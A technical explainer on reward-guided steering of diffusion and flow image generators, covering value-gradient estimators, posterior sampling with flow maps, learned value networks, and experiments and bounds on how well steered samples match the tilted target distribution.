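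$$\nabla V_t(x) \approx \sum_i w_i\, \lambda \Big(\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}(\varepsilon^{(i)}; t, x)\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla r(x_1^{(i)}).$$

Each term measures how the reward of one endpoint changes as the noisy state moves, and the endpoints with high rewards count most.

In the running example at $t=\tfrac12$, the endpoint posterior is $\mathcal{N}(x, \tfrac12)$, so $\Phi = x + \varepsilon/\sqrt2$ samples from it exactly. At $x=0$ the true value gradient is 2. With a single endpoint, the weight is 1 whatever the reward. The gradient-based formula then gives $4 - 2x_1$, which averages 4, the gradient of the expected reward rather than of the log of the averaged exponential. The gradient-free formula gives $2x_1$, which averages 0 because the reward no longer affects the estimate. As the number of endpoints grows, their weighted average approaches 1 and both formulas approach 2.

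Both estimates are ratios of averages, so they are slightly biased for any finite $N$. With 100 endpoints in the example, the bias is about 0.03, upwards for the gradient-based formula and downwards for the gradient-free one. The typical random error is larger, about 0.22.

The two formulas also differ when the reward is constant. The gradient-based formula returns exactly zero, as it should, but the gradient-free one returns the sampling error in the average endpoint. For an image, that error has thousands of components. Potaptchik and colleagues found the gradient-free version more accurate on a two-dimensional toy problem but clearly worse on handwritten digits.

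The estimators in the table differ in where the endpoints come from. The last column gives the result for the running example at $t = \tfrac12$ and $x=0$ with perfectly trained networks.

| What replaces the endpoint posterior | Network evaluations per state | Needs the reward's gradient | Estimate (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mean | 1 | yes | 4 |
| A Gaussian with the right variance | 1 | usually | 2 |
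| $N$ endpoints, each simulated in $M$ steps | $NM$ | no | 2 for large $N$ |
| The endpoint of the noiseless trajectory | 1 | yes | 5.7 |
| $N$ endpoints, each drawn in one step | $N$ | no | 2 for large $N$ |
| A network trained on the exponentiated reward | 1 | no | 2 |
| A network trained on the reward itself | 1 | no | 4 |

### The posterior mean and the Jensen gap

Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), which Chung and co-workers introduced in 2022 for inverse problems, scores the expected clean sample as if it were the only possible endpoint:

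$$V_t(x) \approx \lambda\, r(\hat x_1(x)).$$

Here $\hat x_1(x)$ is the posterior mean, computed from the network's output as $x + (1-t)\,b_t(x)$. The sampler already computes $b_t(x)$, so the extra work is one reward evaluation and a backward pass through the reward and the network. The reward must therefore be differentiable. Many image models generate a latent, a compressed representation that a decoder turns into pixels, and for these the backward pass also runs through the decoder.

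If a blurred photograph could show a dog or a deer, a reward that favours dogs may give the average of the two a low score even though half of the possible endpoints are excellent. The error has a name, the Jensen gap, after the inequality that relates the average of a convex function to the function of the average. It is the difference

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big] - e^{\lambda r(\hat x_1(x))} .$$

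In the running example at the midpoint, the first term is 0.096 at $x=0$ and the second is 0.018, so DPS undervalues the state. At $x=2$ the terms are 0.71 and 1, and DPS overvalues it. Steering uses only the slope of the value function, so an error of the same size everywhere in $V_t$ would do no harm. But here the error in $V_t$ changes with $x$:

$$V_{1/2}(x) - r(\hat x_1(x)) = \frac{(x-2)^2}{2} - \frac12\log 2 .$$

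Its slope at $x=0$ is $-2$, and this turns the true gradient of 2 into an estimate of 4.

DPS does get something right. The derivative of the posterior mean is $\tfrac{t}{(1-t)^2}$ times the covariance of the endpoint posterior, so the DPS correction amounts to moving the expected endpoint by

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1 \mid X_t = x)\,\nabla r(\hat x_1).$$

It pushes only in directions where the possible endpoints differ, and pushes further where they differ more. The true shift has this form when $\lambda$ is small and the reward is close to linear across the plausible endpoints. In the example, the true shift is smaller because the reward flattens as the endpoints approach 2. The DPS gradient is too large by a factor of $1 + 2(1-t)^2/s_t^2$, which is close to 3 at the start of the run, 2 at the midpoint and 1.02 at $t = 0.9$. The estimate is therefore worst early in the run, when errors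 also distort the velocity most.

Learned rewards add a second source of error, because a reward network trained on sharp pictures has little basis for scoring a blurry posterior mean. Fine-tuning can avoid this problem, since each simulated run ends in a finished image. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) tested taking the reward's gradient at that image instead of through the posterior mean. In both flow and diffusion models, this consistently raised the reward faster and gave more reward for the same KL divergence. The change would not help in the running example, because a single random endpoint gives 4 on average, just as the mean does. The improvement therefore probably comes from scoring realistic images rather than from closing the Jensen gap.

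### A Gaussian around the mean

A Gaussian centred on the posterior mean restores some of the missing spread with little extra computation. The network runs once to find the mean, and the estimator draws endpoints $\hat x_1(x) + \sqrt{v}\,\varepsilon^{(i)}$ and uses them in the gradient-based formula. Only the number of reward evaluations grows with $N$. Potaptchik and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind in which the developer chooses the variance $v$ by hand.

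In the running example the endpoint posterior is Gaussian, so the correct variance of $\tfrac12$ gives exactly 2. A different variance $v$ gives $4/(1+2v)$, which is 2.67 for $v=\tfrac14$ and 1.33 for $v=1$. The same draws produce the opposite error in the gradient-free formula, which gives 1.33 for $v=\tfrac14$. A Gaussian that is too narrow makes the reward's slope look too steep, but it also produces too few of the distant endpoints that would receive large weights.

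For images, the right variance depends on the state and the direction. Even the best Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent two distinct possibilities, such as a dog or a deer. Its samples are the blurry average plus noise, and a learned reward is no more reliable on those than on the average itself.

### Simulating endpoints

We can sample as many endpoints as we need by running the pretrained model forward from the noisy state, with fresh noise for each run. Under the memoryless noise schedule, each endpoint is an exact draw from the distribution of endpoints given that state, apart from network error and finite step size. This works for any reward, and the gradient-free formula can use the endpoints directly.

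The obstacle is compute, because each of the $N$ endpoints takes $M$ network evaluations and the sampler needs a new batch at every step of every sample. To get a reference value for one noisy image, Potaptchik and colleagues simulated 200 endpoints in 200 steps each, which took 40,000 evaluations. The gradient-based formula also requires differentiating through all $M$ steps, which they consider too demanding in memory and compute for repeated use.

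Stochastic samplers also need many small steps, because each step adds fresh noise. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the noisy simulation, without any training, with a deterministic one that starts from random noise.

Their construction uses two noisy versions of the same clean sample $x_1$. One is the given state $x$ at time $t$. The other is an inner state at an inner time $s$, made with independent noise:

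$$\bar x_s = (1-s)\,\varepsilon + s\,x_1 .$$

Keep $x$ fixed and let $s$ run from 0 to 1. The inner state then travels from pure noise to a draw from the endpoint posterior of $x$. This is an ordinary flow model whose data distribution happens to be $p_{1|t}(\cdot \mid x)$, so its velocity is

$$\bar b_s(\bar x_s; t, x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid \bar x_s, x] - \bar x_s}{1-s} .$$

The only unknown is the expected clean sample given both noisy versions, and the pretrained network accepts just one. But both versions are Gaussian measurements of $x_1$: $x/t$ has noise variance $(1-t)^2/t^2$, and $\bar x_s/s$ has noise variance $(1-s)^2/s^2$. Averaging them with weights inversely proportional to these variances loses no information about $x_1$. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and the name GLASS stands for Gaussian Latent Sufficient Statistic. The average is itself a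 Gaussian measurement of $x_1$, equivalent to a single noisy version at a later time $t^*$ given by

$$\Big(\frac{t^*}{1-t^*}\Big)^2 = \Big(\frac{t}{1-t}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{s}{1-s}\Big)^2 .$$

If we multiply the average by $t^*$ and give it to the pretrained network at time $t^*$, we get the expected clean sample. For example, two noisy versions at the midpoint together carry as much information about the clean sample as one at $t^* = 0.586$. Each inner step takes one network evaluation, and different starting noise $\varepsilon$ leads to different endpoints.

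Holderrieth and colleagues tested this on a model of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They added noise to images, drew one endpoint for each, and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and reference images (lower is better). With 200 steps, GLASS and the noisy simulation both gave high-quality images. At equal step counts between 2 and 50, GLASS had a significantly better FID. They also compared value estimates with a compute-intensive reference, using an image classifier's log probability as the reward, and GLASS's estimates correlated more closely with it when there were few steps.

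The same construction can stop at an intermediate time $t' < 1$, giving a random step from $x_t$ to $x_{t'}$. The developer can choose how strongly the noise in the two states is correlated, and every choice preserves the distribution $p_{t'}$. One choice reproduces the steps of the memoryless sampler. Holderrieth and colleagues tested these random steps on the image generator FLUX, with 50 evaluations in total. They found that six steps matched the deterministic sampler on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt. The usual noisy sampler scored clearly lower.

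### Looking ahead with a deterministic flow map

GLASS Flows still take several evaluations per endpoint. A flow map needs one. It is a network $X_{t,u}$ that jumps from time $t$ to a later time $u$ along the noiseless trajectory, and developers train such networks mainly to speed up sampling. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, use the jump to $t=1$ as a look-ahead. They score the endpoint $X_{t,1}(x)$ and follow

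$$\lambda\,\nabla X_{t,1}(x)^\top\, \nabla r\big(X_{t,1}(x)\big).$$

This estimate requires a differentiable reward and a backward pass through the flow map. The map's endpoint is a sharp image, so a learned reward can score it properly.

They also show that DPS is the coarsest approximation to the flow-map estimate, since the posterior mean $x + (1-t)b_t(x)$ is the result of a single Euler step from $t$ to 1, whereas the flow map is the result of infinitely many small steps. Although it is more refined, the flow-map estimate is further from the value gradient in the running example. The noiseless trajectory from $x$ at the midpoint ends at $\sqrt2\,x$, so the estimate at $x=0$ is $4\sqrt2 \approx 5.7$, compared with 4 for the posterior mean and 2 for the true gradient.

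However accurate the flow map is, the refinement does not estimate $\nabla V_t$ for the tilted distribution, because it approximates the solution of a different problem. Huang and colleagues, like Mammadov and colleagues, penalize departures from the base velocity of a noiseless sampler instead of targeting the tilted distribution. They prove that, for this problem, the flow-map gradient matches the optimal correction up to an error of order $\lambda^2$.

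No deterministic map can represent the endpoint posterior, because it always returns the same endpoint for the same $x$. The failure is most obvious at $t=0$, where the value function is flat and its gradient is zero. A flow map still assigns each noise vector one finished image with its own reward. In the running example, it returns the starting noise itself, and the estimated gradient at $x=0$ is 4 instead of zero. Across all noisy states, the flow map's endpoints have the right distribution $p_1$, but the map loses the range of endpoints that belong to any one state.

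#### Adding randomness to an existing flow map

In *Diamond Maps*, Holderrieth and colleagues recover some of that range without training a new model. Their Weighted Diamond Maps first add noise to take $x$ back to an earlier time $t' < t$,

$$x_{t'} = \frac{t'}{t}\,x + \sqrt{(1-t')^2 - \frac{t'^2}{t^2}(1-t)^2}\;\,\varepsilon ,$$

and then apply the flow map from there. Different noise gives different endpoints $z$, but these do not in general follow the endpoint posterior. Going back from 0.5 to 0.4 in the running example, for instance, gives them a variance of 0.385 where the posterior has 0.5.

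To correct for this, the method adds several terms to the scaled reward. One, $-\|x - t z\|^2/(2(1-t)^2)$, measures how likely $z$ is to become $x$ when mixed with noise. The others are computed from the score. With the full weights, the estimate converges to the true value gradient as the number of endpoints grows. The method requires a differentiable reward and two evaluations per endpoint, or one with a further approximation.

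The full weights proved unusable for high-resolution images because the correction terms grow with the number of dimensions and outweigh the reward. In their text-to-image experiments, Holderrieth and colleagues therefore weighted endpoints by the reward alone and rescaled each part of the gradient to the same length. The convergence proof does not cover this version.

### Stochastic flow maps

A stochastic flow map $\Phi(\varepsilon; t, x)$ takes random noise and the noisy state, and returns a draw from the endpoint posterior in one evaluation. This makes both formulas for the value gradient practical to compute. Drawing $N$ endpoints takes $N$ evaluations, and the gradient-based formula requires differentiating through one evaluation per endpoint rather than a whole simulation. If the map is accurate, the estimate converges to the true gradient as $N$ grows.

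Two groups developed such models at the same time, Potaptchik and colleagues with Meta Flow Maps and Holderrieth and colleagues with Posterior Diamond Maps. Both start from the inner trajectories of GLASS Flows, which turn noise into samples from the posterior over endpoints given a noisy state. Each noisy state has its own inner flow, with its own flow map. A single network learns all these maps by taking the noisy state and its time as extra inputs.

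#### How a Meta Flow Map learns

The network predicts an average velocity $\hat v_{s,u}$ between inner times $s$ and $u$. Multiplying it by the elapsed time $u-s$ and adding the result to the inner state at time $s$ gives the state at time $u$. We write this jump as $\hat X_{s,u}$.

At first sight, training appears to require samples from the endpoint posterior, which is what the network is supposed to provide. Potaptchik and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to the same data point twice. They draw a real example $x_1$ and two independent noise vectors $x_0$ and $\bar x_0$, and form

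$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \bar x_s = (1-s)\,\bar x_0 + s\,x_1 .$$

The first mixture is the noisy state, and the second is a point on the inner trajectory. Among training pairs with $x_t = x$, the clean examples $x_1$ follow the endpoint posterior of $x$ by definition. Each pair therefore contains one correct posterior sample for its noisy state, even though no state occurs twice.

The diagonal loss trains the network for jumps of zero length, where the average velocity is the instantaneous one:

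$$\big\| \hat v_{s,s}(\bar x_s; t, x_t) - (x_1 - \bar x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

This is ordinary flow matching with an extra input, and its minimiser is the GLASS velocity $\bar b_s$. It leaves longer jumps unconstrained. The consistency loss handles those by requiring that they agree with the instantaneous velocity. One version compares a direct jump from $s$ to $u$ with two shorter jumps through an intermediate time $w$:

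$$\big\| \hat X_{s,u}(\bar x_s; t, x_t) - \hat X_{w,u}\big(\hat X_{s,w}(\bar x_s; t, x_t); t, x_t\big) \big\|^2 .$$

Training holds the two-jump result fixed as the target, so the error changes only the direct jump. Other versions penalize a mismatch between the map's time derivative and the velocity. After training, the jump from $s=0$ to $u=1$ turns fresh noise into an endpoint.

A developer who has a pretrained flow model can distil it by training the new network to imitate it. The GLASS formula gives the exact inner velocity, which replaces the noisy target $x_1 - \bar x_0$ in the diagonal loss and the network's own predictions in the consistency loss. This works only if the pretrained model's starting noise is Gaussian. In either case, the finished map also contains the base velocity, because at $t=0$ the noisy state carries no information and the inner flow is the original one.

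#### What the trained maps achieve

For ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Potaptchik and colleagues distilled a Meta Flow Map with 683 million parameters, starting from an existing deterministic flow map. As a plain image generator, it reached an FID of 3.72 in one step, 2.40 in two and 1.97 in four. The deterministic map scores 2.16, 1.64 and 1.51, so adding the ability to sample posteriors reduced image quality somewhat.

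They then compared its endpoints with those of GLASS Flows run on the deterministic parent model. For the first test they added noise to 50,000 images, drew one endpoint for each and computed the FID. The Meta Flow Map did better at every time and every number of evaluations tested, with the largest lead at a single evaluation. But this FID pools the endpoints of all the noisy images, so it measures only whether they look real and varied as a group. A perfect deterministic flow map would also pass this test, even though it gives each noisy image only one endpoint.

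The second test is more informative about the value function. It used ImageReward with a prompt for a high-quality photograph of a tabby cat. Each method estimated the values of noisy cat pictures from 200 endpoints per picture, and the reference values came from the compute-intensive noisy simulation. The Meta Flow Map's estimates again correlated more closely with the reference at every setting. However, the test covers only one class and one prompt, and correlation does not measure errors in scale. The test also compares values, whereas steering depends on their gradients.

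Posterior Diamond Maps give similar evidence on other data. Holderrieth and colleagues distilled these maps from models of small photographs, faces and ImageNet pictures. On faces, the maps' one-step endpoints had better quality than those of GLASS Flows. The researchers say distillation takes several hours on eight A100 GPUs, even for large models.

They also found that the trained map can make the random steps from $t$ to $t'$ that search methods need. Stopping the inner flow early and averaging its state with $x_t$, as in GLASS, gives exact memoryless steps if the map is perfectly trained. For example, a step from $t = 0.2$ to $t' = 0.25$ requires an inner jump only from 0 to 0.18. Drawing an endpoint and mixing it with noise again is simpler, but it requires a full jump through the network at each step, and the errors accumulate. In their experiments, stopping the inner flow early gave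 significantly better samples than repeated noising.

### Learning the value function itself

If a developer trains a network to predict the value of a noisy state, sampling doesn't require endpoints. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, and the reward need not be differentiable because training uses only the reward's values. However, each reward requires its own network, and a network that predicts the value well may still have a poor gradient.

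Uehara and colleagues describe two ways of training it. The first runs the base model, records the noisy states and the final reward of each run, and regresses the exponentiated reward on the states:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e^{\lambda r(X_1)} - f(X_t, t)\big)^2\Big].$$

The minimiser is $e^{V_t}$, by the same property of squared error that makes flow matching work. In practice, the exponential can let a few high-reward runs dominate the loss. If $\lambda r$ ranges from 0 to 10, for example, the targets range from 1 to about 22,000.

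The second method, soft Q-learning, replaces the final reward with the network's own estimate slightly later in the run. It relies on the identity

$$e^{V_t(x)} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V_{t+h}(X_{t+h})} \mid X_t = x\big],$$

which the memoryless sampler satisfies for any step $h$. The targets vary less, but errors at late times can spread to earlier ones. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) also trains a value function by requiring consistency over time, with an equation derived from a relaxed control problem, and uses its gradient as the target for fine-tuning a flow model.

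#### Reusing an existing reward model

A good reward network for images is trained on a lot of data, and repeating that training on noisy images would take a lot of compute. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) avoids this by joining two pretrained networks. A small connecting layer links the early layers of the diffusion model, which already process noisy latents, to the later layers of the reward model. The method tests many pairs of layers and joins the networks at the pair for which a linear map best predicts the reward model's features from the diffusion model's. A short training run on unlabelled images then adjusts the connecting layer and the reward layers.

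For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the whole procedure took about 10 GPU-hours at 512 by 512 pixels. The main accuracy test measured how often a network picked the image people prefer from a pair. With the HPSv3 reward model, the original network was correct for 85.5% of pairs on clean images, while the stitched network was correct for 84.5% at $t=0.5$ and 75.7% at the noisier $t=0.1$. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a very noisy image does not determine the final image.

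The stitched network is trained to predict the clean image's reward, not the exponential of that reward, so it learns the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r(X_1) \mid X_t = x]$ rather than $V_t$. The paper reports that this trained more stably and notes that the two agree to leading order when the reward's scale is small. In the running example at $\lambda = 0.1$, the expected reward gives a gradient of 0.40, close to the true 0.36. At $\lambda = 1$, it gives 4 instead of 2, the same error as DPS, even though it averages over endpoints.

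The stitched network still outperformed DPS in practice. When guiding the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the reward HPSv2, it cut the time per image from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds and peak memory from 56.4 to 26.0 GB, since the backward pass no longer runs through the full generator and decoder. The score on ImageReward, which was not used for guidance, rose from 0.96 to 1.22. The network also saved compute in fine-tuning, where it can rate a run before the run finishes. With it, the fine-tuning method DiffusionNFT reached nearly identical scores in 84.7 GPU-hours instead of 191.5.

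#### Learning from steered samples

Most value networks learn from noised training data or from runs of the unsteered model. Steering then moves the sampler into higher-reward regions, where the network has few training examples. *Value Matching* (ICLR 2026) instead trains the network on runs steered by its current value estimates. As the network improves, its training data shift towards the states it will evaluate during steered sampling, including high-reward ones that are rare in the original data.

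The method never differentiates through the base model. An earlier version of *Value Matching* describes the network as lightweight and trains it by Monte Carlo estimation from the rewards of sampled runs. Memory use therefore depends on the size of the value network, which the developer can choose, and the reward may be a black box. On image generation and molecular design, the method performed comparably to fine-tuning while using less than 5% of the memory. It was also more stable than classifier guidance and needed fewer samples. A drawback of training on steered runs is that the developer must keep simulating the generator while the value network learns.

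## Steering one sample by gradient

A developer who can estimate the value gradient can steer a sample as it forms by adding the estimated correction to the base velocity at every step. This method reaches high rewards with little compute, but when it uses few endpoints per step, its samples do not follow the tilted distribution, even in the running example.

### The sampling loop

The sampler that Potaptchik and colleagues use draws a starting state $x$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and divides the time from 0 to 1 into $K$ steps of length $h$. Each step has four parts:

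1. Compute the base velocity $b_t(x)$.
2. Draw $N$ noise vectors and turn each into an endpoint with the stochastic flow map, $x_1^{(i)} = \Phi(\varepsilon^{(i)}; t, x)$.
3. Compute the rewards of the endpoints and, from them, an estimate $\hat g$ of the value gradient $\nabla V_t(x)$.
4. Replace $x$ with $x + h\,\big[\,b_t(x) + \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,\hat g\,\big]$.

After the last step, $x$ is the finished sample. A stochastic version adds noise in part 4 and gives $\hat g$ twice the weight. The same loop works with other estimators. DPS, for example, uses the posterior mean as its only endpoint.

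In the running example, consider a particle at $x=0$ at the midpoint, with $N=1$. If the map returns the endpoint 0.5, the gradient-based formula gives $4 - 2(0.5) = 3$. The base velocity is zero and $\sigma_t^2/2$ is 1, so a step of length 0.1 moves the particle to 0.3. The exact correction would have moved it to 0.2.

At the first step, $t=0$, the weight is infinite and the value gradient is zero, so a program cannot compute their product. It has to start slightly later or cap the weight.

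### The ImageNet test

Potaptchik and colleagues ran this loop on their ImageNet Meta Flow Map. The model takes a class label, not text, so any response to a prompt must come from the steering. They fixed the class to tabby cats and steered with three networks trained on human preferences, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. Each network scored the images against the same tabby-cat prompt as in the test of value estimates. The sampler took 250 deterministic steps and used the gradient-based formula.

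The main comparison was with best-of-$N$, which generates $N$ unsteered images and keeps the one with the highest reward. Each method produced 128 final images, so the largest best-of-$N$ setting, $N = 1{,}000$, required generating 128,000 images.

With a single endpoint per step, steering achieved a higher mean reward than best-of-1000 on all three networks, with over 100 times fewer function evaluations. The count includes passes through the reward network and doubles for any evaluation that needs a backward pass, so steering uses $K + 4NK$ evaluations. With one endpoint this is 1,250, against 251,000 for best-of-1000. More endpoints raised the reward further, and 32 per step still used only about an eighth as many evaluations as best-of-1000. DPS used 1,000 evaluations and gave much less reward for its compute.

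A sampler can raise a learned reward by exploiting quirks of the network that computes it. To check for this, the researchers scored the steered images with the two reward networks not used for steering. Those scores did not fall, and many rose substantially. Images steered with HPSv2 beat best-of-1000 on PickScore, and images steered with PickScore beat best-of-1000 on HPSv2.

One detail changes what the experiment can establish. The estimated corrections were often much larger than the base velocity, and following them accurately would have taken far more steps. In all the ImageNet steering runs, the researchers therefore rescaled each correction to the length of the base velocity:

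$$\dot x_t = b_t(x_t) + \|b_t(x_t)\|\,\frac{\hat g}{\|\hat g\|} .$$

This rescaling keeps the direction of the correction and discards its size. With one endpoint, the strength $\lambda$ only multiplies $\hat g$, so it has no effect after rescaling. With several endpoints, $\lambda$ still affects their weights.

In the running example, rescaling breaks the method even if $\hat g$ is the exact value gradient. A particle that starts at $-1$ should finish at 0.76, but the rescaled sampler leaves it at $-0.5$. During the second half of the run, the base velocity points away from the high-reward region, and a correction of equal length can at most cancel it. The one-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, since in an image the correction can point in a direction the base velocity does not oppose. Still, the rescaled sampler no longer targets the tilted distribution.

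Two smaller experiments tested how well the samples matched the target distribution. In the first, the base model was a mixture of three Gaussians in the plane and the reward came from a noisy measurement, so the researchers could sample the exact target. They compared these exact samples with the generated ones using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the distance between two distributions over many one-dimensional projections. The distance fell from 2.49 without steering to 0.51 with the gradient-based formula and 128 endpoints, and to 0.29 with the gradient-free one. In the second, the target was a mixture of five handwritten digits in the ratio 1:1:2:2:4. DPS produced too many of the most heavily weighted digit, while the Meta Flow Map came closer to the right ratio as the number of endpoints grew.

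### Steering in a few steps

Flow map reward guidance, by Huang and colleagues, uses a deterministic flow map, which can shorten the run. At each step, the map first jumps to the next time. From there it predicts the endpoint at $t=1$, and the sampler moves the noisy state along the gradient of the endpoint's reward. The sampler can also replace the first jump by moving the state part of the way towards the predicted endpoint, so that each step takes only one evaluation of the map.

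Gradient steering can either pass the reward's gradient backwards through the flow map or, with less compute, apply the endpoint's gradient directly to the noisy state. Huang and colleagues prove that when the data occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, the backward pass removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Without the backward pass, the sample can follow that part and end up with artefacts.

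They tested both on a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model. The steering reward was a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP. They measured success with GenEval, which scores images using object detectors that are independent of the steering rewards.

| Method | Function evaluations | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unsteered | 50 | 0.66 |
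| Flow map, unsteered | 8 | 0.67 |
| Flow map with best-of-$N$ | 128 | 0.76 |
| Flow map trajectory tilting, which steers many samples at once | 1,400 | 0.77 |
| Flow map reward guidance, with backward pass | 20 | 0.77 |
| Flow map reward guidance, with backward pass | 100 | 0.80 |

The version that needs less computation did well on inverse problems, where the reward is the negative squared measurement error. With as few as three evaluations, it matched or beat earlier methods that used two to ten times as many. With the best settings for each method, its FID for removing motion blur from dog photographs was 23.1, compared with 36.8 for the best-scoring earlier method and 58.6 for DPS.

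The method gets these results by approximating a different control problem, not by sampling the tilted distribution. In the running example, the exact solution of that problem has a variance of 0.06, while the flow-map approximation has a variance of only 0.002, with a mean of 1.91. The low variance may do little harm in deblurring, where one good reconstruction is enough, but it makes the method unsuitable if the user wants to see the range of images consistent with a measurement.

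Huang and colleagues limit the contraction by steering only up to a time $t_{\text{stop}}$ and letting the unsteered flow finish the sample. For human-preference rewards, stopping at $t=0.25$ improved GenEval scores at every budget they tried, and steering to the end produced visible artefacts. In the running example, the same stopping time gives a variance of 0.28, close to the target's 0.33, but the mean reaches only 0.95 instead of 1.33.

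Adding several rewards together creates another source of error. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, bound the error of posterior-mean steering with a sum of $G$ rewards. One term of their bound is proportional to $G(G-1)$ and to the average of $1 - \cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between two of the reward gradients. This term vanishes when the gradients point the same way. When they conflict, their sum can push a sample into regions where the base model had little training data and its velocity is unreliable. To correct this, they train a small network and rely on it mainly where the gradients conflict. On robot-manipulation tasks, this raised the success rate from 9% to 61%.

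### A convergence bound

With enough steps and enough endpoints, the loop does sample the tilted distribution. Potaptchik and colleagues prove for the stochastic version that the distribution $\hat p_1$ of its samples satisfies

$$W_2(\hat p_1, p^*) \le C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt K} + \frac1N\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of steps and $N$ the number of endpoints per step. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. They state that a comparable bound holds for the deterministic version.

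The first term comes from taking finite steps. The second comes from the bias of the estimate, which is of order $1/N$ because the estimate is a ratio of averages. The random errors matter less. Each step uses fresh endpoints, so they partly cancel along the run and contribute only about $1/\sqrt{NK}$. Nothing makes the bias change sign from one step to the next, so more steps do not remove it.

The proof assumes a perfectly trained map, a bounded reward with a bounded gradient, and a noise level that stays between two positive constants. The memoryless schedule violates the last condition at both ends, and the running example's quadratic reward is unbounded. The constant $C$ also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is a limitation for images. The bound therefore guarantees convergence but does not show how many endpoints a developer needs.

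### One endpoint per step over-concentrates

Dandapanthula and Boffi work out what the deterministic loop produces when $N$ is small. They call the estimate from a finite number of endpoints a plug-in estimate. As the steps get shorter, the estimate's random errors average out, and the particle moves as if it followed the estimate's expected value. They solve this motion exactly for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward.

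In the running example, the expected one-endpoint estimate is

$$\frac{2\lambda t}{s_t^2}\Big(2 - \frac{t\,x}{s_t^2}\Big),$$

where $s_t^2 = (1-t)^2 + t^2$. DPS gives the same expression, because for a quadratic reward the average gradient over the endpoint posterior equals the gradient at its mean. The true value gradient is smaller by a factor of $1 + 2\lambda(1-t)^2/s_t^2$. Following the estimate to $t=1$ produces a Gaussian with

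$$\text{mean } = 4\sqrt\lambda\,e^{-\lambda}\int_0^{\sqrt\lambda} e^{w^2}\,dw, \qquad \text{variance } = e^{-2\lambda}.$$

| Strength $\lambda$ | Target: mean, variance | Target: mean reward | One endpoint: mean, variance | One endpoint: mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33, 0.83 | −3.61 | 0.37, 0.82 | −3.46 |
| 1 | 1.33, 0.33 | −0.78 | 2.15, 0.135 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 1.90, 0.05 | −0.06 | 2.12, 0.000000002 | −0.01 |

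When the reward is weak, the steered samples and the target have nearly the same distribution. At $\lambda=1$, samples from one-endpoint steering have less than half the target's variance, and their mean is greater than 2, the point where the reward is highest. As $\lambda$ grows, the target's variance falls in proportion to $1/(1+2\lambda)$, while the variance of the steered samples falls exponentially.

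Following a reward's gradient can carry samples past the reward's maximum. At the midpoint of the run, the average particle has reached 1.45. The unsteered flow would carry it from there to 2.05, so it needs no further push. But the estimate is based on the particle's endpoint posterior, which is centred on 1.45, so it keeps pushing the particle outward. Later corrections point back towards 2, but by then their weight $(1-t)/t$ is too small to undo the overshoot.

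This example has no neural reward to exploit and no error in the base model. Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that the finite number of endpoints is enough to cause reward hacking, which earlier work had attributed to the complexity of learned rewards or to biases in training.

### What a high mean reward can hide

At every strength in the table, the inaccurate sampler, one-endpoint steering, has a higher mean reward than the tilted distribution it targets, so mean reward alone cannot distinguish accurate tilting from over-concentration. The KL penalty reverses the order. At $\lambda=1$, one-endpoint steering has a KL divergence of 2.88 from the base distribution, which lowers its objective to $-3.04$, compared with $-1.88$ for the target.

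The ImageNet comparison reports mean rewards but no measure of diversity or of distance from the base model. It shows that steering finds images that preference networks rate above the best of a thousand unsteered ones, using a small fraction of the compute. But the steered cats may be less varied than the tilted distribution requires. The cross-checks with other rewards don't rule this out, because all three networks predict human preference, and a sampler that produced the same attractive cat every time could score well on all of them.

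Reward rose with more endpoints in the ImageNet runs, but this is not a sign of convergence to the target. In the running example, more accurate estimation lowers the mean reward, from $-0.16$ with one endpoint to $-0.78$ in the limit. The ImageNet trend is probably the opposite because of the rescaling, which fixes the length of each correction. Extra endpoints can then change only the correction's direction, and averaging over more of them makes that direction less noisy.

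### Why more endpoints help only slowly

The obvious remedy is to draw more endpoints. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, the samples produced with $N$ endpoints stay within a distance of order $\sqrt{\log N}$ of those produced with one, which limits how much $N$ endpoints can improve the samples.

The true correction depends on the mean of the endpoint posterior after reweighting by reward. The estimate replaces that mean with a weighted average of $N$ draws, which cannot lie beyond the most extreme draw. For Gaussian draws, the expected maximum in any direction is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations from the mean. If the reweighted mean lies further out than this, no choice of weights can reach it on average. The estimated endpoint then falls short of the high-reward region, and the gradient is too steep.

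At the midpoint of the running example, with $x=0$, reweighting moves the mean from 0 to 1, or $\sqrt2$ standard deviations. Three endpoints are enough to satisfy $\sqrt{2\log N} \ge \sqrt2$, and with 100 the bias falls to about 0.03. If the sample instead consists of $d$ independent copies of the example, with their rewards summed, the required shift grows to $\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations, so $N$ must be at least $e^d$. With ten copies, that means more than 22,000 endpoints before the estimate can be right even on average.

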